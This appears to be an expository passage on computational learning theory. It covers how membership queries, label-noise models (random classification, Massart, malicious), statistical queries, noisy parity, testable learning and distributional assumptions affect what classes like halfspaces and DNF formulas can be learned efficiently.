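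The invented answers do not affect A's guarantee, because inputs outside the sample have probability zero in step 3, so their labels change neither the error of any hypothesis nor OPT. A must therefore output a hypothesis that is nearly optimal on the sample, and by step 1 this hypothesis is also nearly optimal under D.

The same trick fails when A relies on correct labels. A learner for monotone DNF formulas might query an input outside the sample, and the answer "no" could contradict every monotone DNF formula that fits the sample. The learner's guarantee would then not apply. An agnostic learner must handle any set of labels, so no answer can violate its assumptions.

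Step 3 replaces D with a distribution over the sample, so the proof requires A to work under every distribution. An algorithm designed for uniformly random inputs might fail under that distribution, and queries can be very useful when inputs are uniform. Parities are the simplest example. If labels and parities are written as 1 or −1, a parity with error e has a Fourier coefficient of 1 − 2e, so the best parity has the largest coefficient. A parity that agrees with 80 percent of the labels has a coefficient of 0.6. The squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most two parities can have coefficients this large. Kushilevitz and Mansour's search uses queries to find them in polynomial time, even if the labels don't come from a parity.

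Without queries, this task is equivalent to learning parities when labels are randomly flipped, and the best algorithm that Feldman cites takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time. To avoid assuming that this problem is hard, he constructed another class for which queries help under the uniform distribution if one-way functions exist. The class combines pseudorandom functions with error-correcting codes that hide the functions' keys. A learner with queries can recover the key even when many labels are wrong, but no efficient learner can recover it from random examples.

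Queries also appear to help with more natural classes. Lange and Qiao give the example of k-juntas, which take poly(n) · 2^(O(k)) time to learn with queries under the uniform distribution. If it is hard to find a parity of k variables from noisy labels, learning juntas agnostically from random examples takes n^(Ω(k)) time. For halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) cites a proper agnostic learner that takes n^(poly(1/ε)) time with random examples. It also cites one that uses queries and runs in time polynomial in n, with an exponent that does not grow as ε shrinks.

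## How much do milder assumptions about label noise help?

When an opponent can choose which labels to change, efficient halfspace learners seem unable to do much better than guessing. Two of the models below restrict the opponent more than the agnostic model does, and one also lets the opponent change the inputs. In each row, f is the target concept and η is a noise rate below 1/2.

| Model | What happens to an example (x, f(x)) |
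|---|---|
| Random classification noise | The label flips with probability η |
| Massart noise | The label flips with a probability η(x) that depends on x but never exceeds η |
| Agnostic learning | An opponent changes the labels of inputs with total probability OPT |
| Malicious noise | With probability η, an opponent replaces both the input and the label |

### Random classification noise

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the random classification noise model in 1988. The learner receives noisy labels, but its hypothesis must have error at most ε measured against the correct labels.

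Suppose a hypothesis h has error e against f. It disagrees with a noisy label if h is wrong and the label is correct, or if h is right and the label has flipped. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

On average, the target disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and no hypothesis disagrees with fewer. The concept with the fewest disagreements is still a good choice, but the noise makes it harder to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. When η = 0.4, the target disagrees with 40 percent of the labels and a hypothesis with error 0.1 disagrees with 42 percent.

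To see how many examples this takes, compare the target with one hypothesis whose error is above ε. They differ on more than εm of the m examples, on average. The bad hypothesis can look at least as good as the target only if at least half of the labels on those examples have flipped. The probability of this is at most e^(−εm(1−2η)²/2), so by the union bound

m = (2/(ε(1 − 2η)²)) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

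examples are enough. For conjunctions over 20 variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 500 examples when η = 0 and 12,500 when η = 0.4, which is 25 times as many.

No learner can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². Suppose two concepts differ only on an input b whose probability is just over ε. In m examples, the learner sees about εm labels for b, each correct with probability 1 − η, and must determine which label is more likely. This is like determining which side of a slightly biased coin is more likely, and it takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2η)² labels.

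Finding the concept with the fewest disagreements can take exponential time, and one wrong label can make faster algorithms fail. If the target is x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ and the label of 0110 flips from no to yes, the elimination algorithm deletes both of the target's literals. Angluin and Laird found an efficient algorithm for conjunctions that works for every η below 1/2. Kearns later gave a general method for making learners tolerate this noise.

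### Statistical queries

In Kearns's statistical query model, the learner receives estimates of averages over labelled examples instead of the examples themselves. For each query, it chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The answer is within τ of the average of φ(x, f(x)) under D. An efficient learner makes polynomially many queries, each with a φ that is quick to evaluate and a τ no smaller than 1/poly(n, 1/ε). With correct labels, we can answer a query by averaging φ over roughly 1/τ² random examples.

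The elimination algorithm needs only queries of this kind. For each literal, let P be the probability that the literal is false and the correct label is yes. P is zero for every literal in the target. The learner asks for P with tolerance ε/4n and deletes the literal if the answer exceeds ε/4n. It never deletes a literal of the target, and every literal it keeps has P at most ε/2n. It keeps at most 2n literals, so the hypothesis has error at most ε.

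Now suppose the labels are noisy, and let q be the probability that the literal is false, which the learner can estimate without labels. The probability that the literal is false and the noisy label is yes is

(1 − η)P + η(q − P) = ηq + (1 − 2η)P.

To recover P, the learner subtracts ηq from the noisy frequency and divides the result by 1 − 2η. For example, let the target be x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, with uniformly random inputs and η = 0.4. For the literal x₁, the noisy frequency is 0.2, so P = (0.2 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0. For x₂, it is 0.225, so P = (0.225 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0.125. The learner therefore keeps x₁ and deletes x₂.

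Dividing by 0.2 makes any sampling error five times larger, so the learner needs 25 times as many examples for the same precision. If the learner knows only an upper bound on η, it can try several values and keep the hypothesis that disagrees least with a new noisy sample.

The same correction works for every query. If we write labels as 1 and −1, any query φ(x, y) has the form a(x) + b(x)·y, where a(x) is the average of φ's two possible values at x and b(x) is half their difference. Noise leaves the average of a(x) unchanged and multiplies the average of b(x)·y by 1 − 2η. Every class that is efficiently learnable with statistical queries is therefore efficiently learnable with random classification noise, for any η below 1/2.

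According to Servedio, most of the standard PAC algorithms have versions that use only statistical queries. Linear programming for halfspaces has no obvious version of this kind, because a single wrong label can mean that no halfspace fits the sample. But in the 1990s Avrim Blum and three co-authors found another polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces that can be run with statistical queries alone. It also works for polynomial threshold functions, so for any fixed noise rate η below 1/2, DNF formulas with polynomially many terms are still learnable in 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) time under every distribution.

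### Why parities defeat statistical queries

Gaussian elimination learns parities from correct labels, but it uses each label as an exact equation. In the earlier example, four labels identified the parity of bits 1 and 3. If the label of the first input, 1100, flips from yes to no, the equations become

a₁ + a₂ = 0, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, a₁ + a₂ + a₄ = 1, a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 1.

The only solution to these equations is the parity of bit 4 alone, which disagrees with the target on half of all inputs. With 100 bits, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about one in 38,000 when η = 0.1 and less than 10⁻²² when η = 0.4.

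Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently from noise-free examples, but no statistical query algorithm can learn them efficiently, even under the uniform distribution. The proof uses the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero.

1. Take any query, written as a(x) + b(x)·y. The average of a(x) is the same for every target. If the target is a parity, the average of b(x)·f(x) is the Fourier coefficient of b for that parity. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these coefficients add up to at most the average of b², which is at most 1/4.
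2. At most 1/(4τ²) parities can therefore have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the average of a(x) is a valid answer to the query. If the learner always receives this answer, each query rules out at most 1/(4τ²) parities.
3. A hypothesis with error at most 1/4 against some parity has a Fourier coefficient of at least 1/2 for it. The squares of the hypothesis's coefficients add up to 1, so it can be this accurate for at most four parities. The learner must therefore rule out almost all of the 2ⁿ parities before it can choose a hypothesis.

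With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most 250,000 of about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner needs more than 10²⁴ queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general theorem, that the learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. Unlike the cryptographic hardness results, it needs no unproven assumption.

The argument also applies to DNF formulas. A parity of ten bits is a DNF formula with 512 terms, and there are about 10²³ such parities on 1,000 variables. With τ = 0.001, a statistical query learner needs about 10¹⁸ queries to distinguish them. Parities of log₂ n bits have DNF formulas with n/2 terms, and the number of these parities grows faster than any polynomial in n. Even under the uniform distribution, a polynomial-time DNF learner that uses only random examples would therefore have to use a method that cannot be implemented with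 statistical queries.

### Learning parity with noise

The lower bound leaves open whether some other algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels. Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found one that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time for any fixed η below 1/2. Like Gaussian elimination, it adds equations together, but it adds far fewer at a time. The sum of t noisy labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^t/2,

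so long sums are almost worthless. With n = 256 and η = 0.1, a sum of 256 labels is better than a guess by less than 10⁻²⁴.

*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes how the algorithm works on uniformly random inputs. For n = 256, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Divide the 256 bits into four blocks of 64. Draw a small multiple of 2⁶⁴ examples and group together those with the same last block.
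2. In each group, choose one example, add it to all the others modulo 2, labels included, and then discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now all zeros.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining example is a sum of eight original ones, and only its first block can contain 1s.
4. Look for an example whose input is 1 followed by 255 zeros. Its label is a guess at a₁, the number that says whether bit 1 belongs to the parity.

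The guess is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8⁸/2, or about 58 percent. A majority vote over about a thousand repetitions with new examples then gives a₁ reliably, and the learner finds the other bits in the same way. The total number of steps is far below the 2²⁵⁶ needed to try every parity. Using more blocks would reduce the number of groups but make the sums longer. With about (log₂ n)/2 blocks, each sum has at most √n labels, and the number of repetitions is small compared with the number of examples in each repetition.

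This algorithm also shows that some classes are efficiently learnable with random noise but not with statistical queries. One such class is the parities that use only the first k bits, where k is about log n · log log n. The algorithm learns them in 2^(O(k/log k)) time, which is polynomial in n. A statistical query learner must distinguish 2^k such parities, and 2^k grows faster than any polynomial in n.

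The algorithm needs almost as many examples as steps. In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for any constant γ > 0, by adding up random groups of real examples to make artificial ones. This increases the running time to 2^(O(n/log log n)). In September 2026, Kothari and colleagues wrote that nobody had improved on either algorithm in over 20 years. They adapted both to the related problem of certifying that no parity fits much more than half of the labels. Noisy parity is not among the 40 topics that the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists under theoretical computer science.

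Faster algorithms exist for special cases, such as inputs with only k ones. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes noisy parity labels on such inputs from coin flips in n^(O(k)) time. With k = 3 and a noise rate of n^(−0.9), it reduces the number of examples needed from about n^1.2 to about n^1.1.

Many cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that noisy parity is hard. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call it a central open question whether the hardness of the worst instances implies that random ones are hard.

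### Massart noise

With Massart noise, the learner knows the upper limit η but not the rate η(x) at which each input's label is flipped. Equivalently, the label is correct with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an opponent chooses it. The opponent may choose the correct label, so there can be much less noise than at a constant rate η. Learning is still harder, because the learner no longer knows how much to correct each average.

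In the example with target x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ and η = 0.4, the noisy frequency for x₂ was 0.225. If the opponent reduces the flip rate from 0.4 to 1/3 on negative inputs where x₂ is false, the frequency falls to 0.2, the correction gives 0 instead of 0.125, and the learner wrongly keeps x₂.

Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether disjunctions are efficiently learnable with this kind of noise, and Edith Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in 1997. For decades, nobody knew how to guarantee even 49 percent error when at most 1 percent of the labels flip. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces that works under every distribution. Its error is at most η + ε measured against the noisy labels, and at most 2η + ε against the correct ones.

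The algorithm is simplest when every example lies at least some distance γ from the target's boundary, which we can assume passes through the origin. For a weight vector w of length at most 1, the rule "yes when w·x is positive" is more confident about x the larger |w·x| is. The algorithm charges the rule (1 − λ)|w·x| for each wrong answer and credits it λ|w·x| for each right one, where λ is slightly above η. If the rule is wrong about the label of x with probability err(x), the expected charge at x is

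(err(x) − λ)|w·x|.

For the target's own weights, err(x) equals η(x), which is below λ, so the expected charge is negative everywhere. The algorithm then has three steps.

1. Find the w with the lowest average charge. This is a convex optimization problem, so gradient descent can solve it, and the minimum is negative.
2. Find a threshold T such that the rule's error is at most η + ε on the inputs where |w·x| ≥ T. One must exist, because if the error were above λ beyond every threshold, the average charge would be positive.
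3. Use the rule on those inputs, remove them, and repeat on the rest.

Suppose η is 0.1, half of the inputs have |w·x| = 0.1 and err(x) = 0.4, and the other half have |w·x| = 0.5 and err(x) = 0.02. With λ about 0.1, the average charge is 0.015 − 0.020 = −0.005. The rule's error is 21 percent overall but 2 percent on the half where |w·x| = 0.5. The algorithm keeps the rule for that half and searches for another rule for the remaining inputs.

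The final hypothesis is a decision list of halfspaces, so the learner is improper. Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that minimizing a single convex function over all the inputs cannot guarantee even weak learning. When there is no minimum distance γ between the inputs and the boundary, they first transform the data so that every possible boundary has enough inputs some distance from it.

Feature expansion extends the result to polynomial threshold functions, so DNF formulas with polynomially many terms are learnable to error η + ε with Massart noise in 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) time.

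### Can an efficient learner do better than η?

OPT is the average of the flip rate η(x), and it can be far below the upper bound η. If the flip rate is 0.3 on 1 percent of inputs and zero on the rest, OPT is 0.003, but the algorithm guarantees only an error of about 0.3. With unlimited time, a learner could reach an error of OPT + ε, as in agnostic learning.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) proved in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient statistical query learner for halfspaces can guarantee an error below a constant times η. This holds even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log n)^c), for any constant c below 1. The result could not extend to an OPT far below 1/n, because a sample large enough for learning would then probably contain no wrong labels.

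Their proof uses data that look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that hidden direction, the inputs with each label still nearly match the Gaussian's first several moments (the averages of z, z², z³ and so on), so a statistical query reveals almost nothing about which direction it is. Halfspaces cannot produce such data directly, so the proof starts with polynomial threshold functions and turns them into halfspaces by feature expansion. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) raised the lower bound from a constant times η to η itself.

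Parities show that a statistical query lower bound does not rule out every efficient algorithm. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2022) therefore proves a lower bound on error for all polynomial-time learners, again a constant times η. The proof assumes that learning with errors, the lattice problem behind Vardi's results, takes at least subexponential time.

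That assumption still stands, although related ones have been broken. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported on November 30 that an AI had discovered a quantum algorithm that solves two structured versions of the problem, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in n^(polylog(n)) time. The general version, which the Massart result uses, appears to be unaffected. Researchers designing learning algorithms have settled for an error of η + ε as their goal, according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025).

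### Malicious noise

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an opponent who knows the target, the distribution and the learner's algorithm chooses both the input and the label. With Massart noise, the more common label of every input is still the correct one, so enough examples would reveal the target. With malicious noise, the opponent can concentrate all the fake examples on one input, which can make the wrong label more common there.

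Kearns and Ming Li showed that this limits the tolerable noise rate to the order of ε, regardless of the number of examples or the running time. Suppose two concepts f and g agree on an input a and differ on an input b, which has probability p just over ε. When f is the target, the opponent always supplies b with the label that g gives it, and when g is the target, b with f's label. If

η = (1 − η)p,

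fake copies of b are as common as genuine ones. The learner then sees exactly the same distribution of examples for both targets and must guess the label of b. A wrong guess gives an error of p, which is more than ε.

Solving for η gives p/(1 + p), so learning fails at a noise rate just above ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 9 percent. Among 1,100 examples, about 100 are then fake copies of b, and the 1,000 genuine examples include about 100 correctly labeled copies. Servedio gives a threshold of 2ε/(1 + 2ε) that applies even to randomized hypotheses. Such a hypothesis can label b by a fair coin toss, which halves its worst-case error.

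With unlimited time, a learner can tolerate a noise rate of order ε by finding a hypothesis that fits most of the sample. Efficient learners generally tolerate less. Kearns and Li's general method runs an ordinary learner on many separate samples and uses new examples to choose the best hypothesis. If the learner needs s examples, the method tolerates a noise rate of about (log s)/s, because at that rate about one sample in s contains no fake examples. For s = 250, the rate is about 2.2 percent, and roughly one sample in 270 has no fake examples.

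Servedio notes that improving on this method under every distribution seems hard for all but trivial classes. The method offers almost no protection for DNF formulas. Klivans and Servedio's algorithm for learning them uses up to 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) examples, so the noise rate the method can tolerate shrinks almost as fast as the running time grows.

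## Can a distributional assumption be checked or weakened?

A learner designed for the uniform or the Gaussian distribution has no guarantee on other data, so its user needs some reason to believe that the data follow that distribution. Checking this directly is impractical. Distinguishing the uniform distribution on n-bit strings from one that is far from it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

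Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022) point out in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* that no finite number of examples is enough to verify that a distribution is Gaussian. This is because, as with the uniform distribution on an interval, a small sample from a huge finite set of Gaussian points would almost certainly look just like Gaussian data.

When the labels are correct, the user can skip the check and measure the hypothesis's error on new examples. That doesn't work in agnostic learning, because nobody knows OPT. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a halfspace learner's hypothesis has error 0.25 on new data. The user can't tell whether every halfspace has error at least 0.24, in which case the learner has succeeded, or whether some halfspace is almost perfect and the learner missed it because the data weren't Gaussian.

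### Testable learning

In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) proposed pairing the learner with a tester that accepts or rejects a sample. For a class C and an assumed distribution D, the pair must meet two conditions.

- Whatever distribution the data come from, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's hypothesis has error above OPT + ε.
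- If the inputs do come from D, the tester probably accepts.

A tester that always rejects violates the second condition, and one that always accepts violates the first unless the learner works under every distribution. The tester needs to reject only the distributions on which the learner would fail, not every distribution other than D, so its task can be much easier than testing whether the distribution is D.

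For halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, the tester compares the sample's low-degree moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, with their Gaussian values. Under a standard Gaussian, the averages of x₁, x₁², x₁³ and x₁⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3, and the average of x₁²x₂² is 1. The tester rejects if any moment up to some degree is too far from its Gaussian value. It sets aside inputs with very large coordinates, which could distort the averages, and rejects if there are too many such inputs. If the tester accepts, the learner runs polynomial regression.

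Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that when the moments match, the data can't concentrate near any hyperplane or spread out too far in any direction. Halfspaces therefore still have good low-degree approximations, and the tester and learner together run in n^(Õ(1/ε⁴)) time.

### Why low-degree averages are enough

Polynomial regression needs a polynomial that is close on average to the best concept c under P, the distribution the data come from. Suppose a polynomial q of degree k is close to c under the assumed distribution D. The distance between them is the average of |q − c|, which is not a polynomial, so P could have the same moments as D and still put most of its probability where q is far from c.

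Gollakota and colleagues therefore use two polynomials of degree k, one on each side of c. They satisfy l(x) ≤ c(x) ≤ u(x) for every x, and u − l averages at most ε under D. Since u is never below c, the distance between them is just u − c, and

average of (u − c) under P ≤ average of (u − l) under P = average of (u − l) under D ≤ ε.

The equality holds because u − l is a polynomial of degree k, so its average depends only on moments that the tester has checked. The polynomial u is therefore close to c under P, so regression also works under P.

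Conjunctions on uniform bits give a simple example. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a conjunction of at most k literals is itself a polynomial of degree at most k, so it can serve as both l and u. For a longer conjunction, l can be 0 and u can be the product of the first k literals, which averages 2^(−k). With 100 bits and k = 5, the tester checks about 79 million averages, one for each parity of at most five bits. If they all match those of uniform data, regression achieves an error of about OPT + 0.03, apart from sampling error. The data may still be far from uniform. For example, the inputs might be drawn uniformly from the strings with an even number of 1s. The tester would accept them because any five of their bits are uniform, and the guarantee would hold.

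Moments estimated from a sample are never exact. If each is off by at most τ, the average of a polynomial is off by at most τ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so l and u can't have very large coefficients. Gollakota and colleagues proved that suitable polynomials exist exactly when approximate moment matching "fools" the class, meaning that if the moments of P and D approximately match, every concept in the class labels about the same fraction of points positive under both.

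Pseudorandomness researchers had already proved this for several classes on uniform bits, including halfspaces and constant-depth circuits. For these classes, testable learning takes about as long as the best known agnostic learning algorithms, which have no tester. The same is true of halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution, where the new method lowered the running time to n^(Õ(1/ε²)).

### Monotone functions and the price of a tester

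Some classes are much harder to learn testably. Under the uniform distribution, polynomial regression learns monotone functions agnostically in 2^(Õ(√n/ε²)) time, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester and learner for this class have a combined running time of 2^(Ω(n)).

To see why, draw a million random 100-bit strings. For two random strings, the chance that one has a 1 everywhere the other does is about 6 · 10⁻¹³. This probably happens for none of the 5 · 10¹¹ pairs, and if so, any labeling of the million strings fits some monotone function. Label each string by a coin flip, and let P be uniform on the strings. A few hundred examples from P will probably contain no repeats, so they look exactly like uniformly random inputs with coin-flip labels, which the tester has to accept. Some monotone function fits all million labels, so OPT is 0 under P, but the learner can't predict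 the labels it hasn't seen. The number of strings in this argument can grow exponentially with n.

The sample size that testable learning needs depends on the Rademacher complexity of C under D, which measures how well the concepts in C can fit coin-flip labels on a random sample. Gollakota and colleagues proved that the sample must be large enough that even the best-fitting concept does little better than guessing on these labels, and that such a sample is enough. Ordinary learning under a known distribution has no such requirement. For example, Kulkarni's class of finite sets and the whole interval can be learned from one example under the uniform distribution, but no tester can make it testably learnable, because the finite sets can fit any labels on any sample.

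### What queries add to testable learning

Feldman showed that membership queries can speed up agnostic learning under one fixed distribution, but not when the learner must work under every distribution. Testable learning lies between these two settings, since it assumes one distribution but has a guarantee for all of them. In December 2025, Lange and Qiao proved that queries give testable learning little extra speed when the assumed distribution D is spread over so many inputs that repeats are rare. If a testable learner with queries takes time t for such a D, an ordinary agnostic learner for D takes time polynomial in t with random examples alone.

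The proof uses the testable learner to tell whether labels come from a concept in C or from coin flips, and a procedure that can do this can be converted into an agnostic learner. In the simplest case, D is uniform and every concept labels half of all inputs positive.

1. Choose a random function g by flipping a coin for each input. Keep only the examples whose label agrees with g.
2. Run the testable learner on some of the kept examples, and answer its queries with g.
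3. If it rejects, or if its hypothesis does well on the other kept examples, conclude that the labels come from a concept. Otherwise, conclude that they are coin flips.

If the labels are coin flips, every input is equally likely to be kept, so the kept inputs are still uniform. The learner must then accept, and its hypothesis is wrong about half the time. If the labels come from a concept f in C, f fits every kept example and OPT is 0. The kept inputs may no longer be uniform, so the learner may reject, but if it accepts, its hypothesis must be accurate. The queries don't help the learner, because g's values outside the sample are random.

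For example, if learning a parity of k variables from noisy random examples takes n^(Ω(k)) time, then every testable learner for these parities takes that long too, even with queries. Kushilevitz and Mansour's fast search for the best parity would then have no testable counterpart.

The July 2026 paper *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* uses queries for a different purpose, to obtain testable learners that are proper, meaning that they output a member of C. Polynomial regression outputs the sign of a polynomial, which is usually not in C. The paper gives proper testable learners for halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution and for decision trees under the uniform distribution. The learner draws its own inputs from D, requests their labels and runs a proper agnostic learner designed for D. It then has to check that the resulting hypothesis will perform as well under P.

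An existing improper testable learner can do most of this check. It is run on an equal mixture of inputs from P, labeled "yes", and inputs from D, labeled "no". If P and D are the same, the learner must accept, and no hypothesis can beat guessing. If some concept outputs "yes" noticeably more often under one distribution than the other, that concept or its negation beats guessing, so the learner either rejects or returns a hypothesis that also beats guessing. With queries to the labeling function f, the test can also compare how often each concept disagrees with f under P and under D.

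Queries improve the form of the hypothesis but do not make these learners faster than testable learners that use only random examples, so the learners are consistent with Lange and Qiao's theorem. They run in time n^(O(1/ε²)) + 2^(poly(1/ε)) for halfspaces and (n/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))) for decision trees with s leaves. An ordinary query learner for the uniform distribution learns such trees in polynomial time.

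Without queries, the same approach gives a proper hypothesis with error at most 3 · OPT + ε. The learner finds an improper hypothesis h with error close to OPT, then uses h to answer its own queries. The best concept disagrees with h on at most about 2 · OPT of the inputs, so the proper hypothesis does too. Adding the error of h, which is about OPT, gives the bound.

Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries also can't make testable learning much faster than testable learning from random examples. Their theorem doesn't settle this for monotone functions, because it compares testable query learners with ordinary agnostic learners. Ordinary agnostic learners take only 2^(Õ(√n)) time for constant ε, so a testable learner with queries might still take less time than the 2^(Ω(n)) bound.

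Queries are more useful when the labels are correct but the distribution changes after training. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that may decline to classify unfamiliar inputs but must classify all but a small fraction of inputs like those in training. Without queries, learning halfspaces in this way under arbitrary distributions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas from random examples. Queries reduce the time to polynomial, because the learner can locate the boundary directly instead of inferring it from the training data.

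### Splitting a distribution into simple pieces

Another approach is to weaken the assumption about D, rather than test it, so that the learner works for a large family of distributions. For example, suppose x₁ always equals x₂ and the remaining bits are uniform. A decision tree that splits on x₁ and then x₂ divides the inputs into four groups. Two of these have probability zero, and the remaining bits are uniform within each of the other two. Let d be the smallest depth of a decision tree that splits D into uniform pieces in this way. Then d is 0 for the uniform distribution and at most n for any distribution.

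*Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn a learner for the uniform distribution into one for any distribution whose probabilities are computed by a shallow decision tree. The concept class must be closed under fixing variables, as DNF formulas and halfspaces are. The method first finds the tree, then runs the uniform learner separately at each leaf. To find the tree, it generally has to request random inputs in which certain bits have fixed values, which the PAC model doesn't allow.

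Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, proved that the learner can't identify the tree from a feasible number of random examples, but doesn't need to. It can try every tree of depth d, run the uniform learner at each leaf, and keep the combination that makes the fewest mistakes on new examples. Since the correct tree is among the candidates and gives an accurate hypothesis, the hypothesis from any other tree chosen in its place must be about as accurate.

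The learner doesn't have to try all of the roughly 9 · 10¹³ full trees of depth 3 on 100 variables. A tree's mistakes are the sum of the mistakes at its leaves, so the learner can find the best subtree for each region separately, and there are only about 1.3 million regions. If the uniform learner runs in polynomial time, the whole procedure takes n^(O(d)) time and 2^(O(d)) · poly(n) examples.

The 2025 method also works with pieces whose bits are independent but biased. If every bit is independently 1 with probability 0.6, splitting D into uniform pieces takes depth n, but allowing biased pieces reduces the depth to 0. With correct labels, the learner doesn't need to know d. It can try d = 0, 1, 2 and so on until its error on new examples is low enough. Its accuracy guarantee then covers every distribution, and only the resources it needs depend on how complicated D is.

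### Smooth and samplable distributions

A different condition, σ-smoothness, requires that D give no input more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. An event with probability p under the uniform distribution then has probability at most p/σ under D.

Verbeurgt's algorithm for DNF formulas works under σ-smooth distributions with almost no change, because it relies on uniform inputs only when it ignores long terms. A term with t literals is now true with probability at most 2^(−t)/σ, so the learner has to raise its limit on t by log₂(1/σ). If some inputs are up to 1,000 times as likely as under the uniform distribution, the limit rises by ten literals. With queries, a learner can run Jackson's algorithm on uniform inputs to reach error σε, and its hypothesis has error at most ε under every σ-smooth distribution.

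Smoothness rules out the distribution Kearns and Valiant use to prove that Boolean formulas are hard to learn. It does not make general circuits learnable, because pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even from uniform inputs.

A much weaker condition is that D is samplable, meaning that a small circuit can turn coin flips into inputs distributed according to D. The learner doesn't see this circuit but may take time polynomial in its size. By itself, this condition removes few of the known obstacles. The eavesdropper in the encryption proofs generates her own examples, so their distribution is samplable. The distribution in the graph-colouring proof is also samplable, because a circuit can contain the whole list of examples.

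Under the condition, polynomial-size circuits would become learnable if NP problems were easy on average, which is a weaker assumption than P = NP. Easy on average means that efficient algorithms solve almost all instances that an efficient process generates. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that the circuits would then be learnable even agnostically.

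The proof measures how far the data can be compressed. A circuit with 20 inputs and 100 gates takes about 1,400 bits to describe. If such a circuit labels 10,000 examples, the labels add at most about 1,400 bits to the shortest description of the inputs, while coin-flip labels would add about 10,000. If NP is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. It can therefore tell the two kinds of labels apart, which is enough for agnostic learning. The proof needs D to be samplable so that the time limit barely changes the description length of the inputs.

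This result would undermine cryptography, since one-way functions can't exist if NP is easy on average. Most researchers expect one-way functions to exist.

The table compares these conditions for DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, using random examples only.

| Condition on D | Running time |
|---|---|
| None | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))) |
| Samplable | 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))), or polynomial if NP is easy on average |
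| A tree of depth d splits D into uniform pieces | n^(O(d + log(n/ε))) |
| σ-smooth | n^(O(log(n/(εσ)))) |
| Uniform | n^(O(log(n/ε))) |

### Is the distribution-free requirement too strict?

Goldberg and colleagues call the distribution-free model "overly pessimistic" and prefer samplable distributions. The hardness proofs give this view some support. Simple classes appear hard to learn because an opponent can choose D to hide a difficult problem, such as factoring, but no such opponent chooses which animals a learner will see.

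Blanc and colleagues (2025) attribute the imbalance between positive and negative results to the same freedom, yet they also call that freedom "a notable strength" of the model. Attributes in real data are correlated in ways nobody knows beforehand, and a guarantee for independent bits doesn't cover such data. Feature expansion and boosting also create new distributions, so they need learners that work on whatever distribution results.

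The disagreement is partly about which distributions occur in practice. Encryption is an efficient process that can produce examples from a hard distribution, so requiring that the data be generated efficiently doesn't exclude the hard cases. Assuming that the distribution is uniform or smooth excludes more of them, but is harder to justify for real data.

Testable learning protects the user from trusting a bad hypothesis, but the tester only has to accept the distribution it was designed for. For example, if no animal lives both in the wild and in a circus, a moment test for uniform bits rejects the data when it compares those two attributes. The user then gets no hypothesis, even for a class such as conjunctions, which the elimination algorithm could have learned from the same data if the labels were correct.
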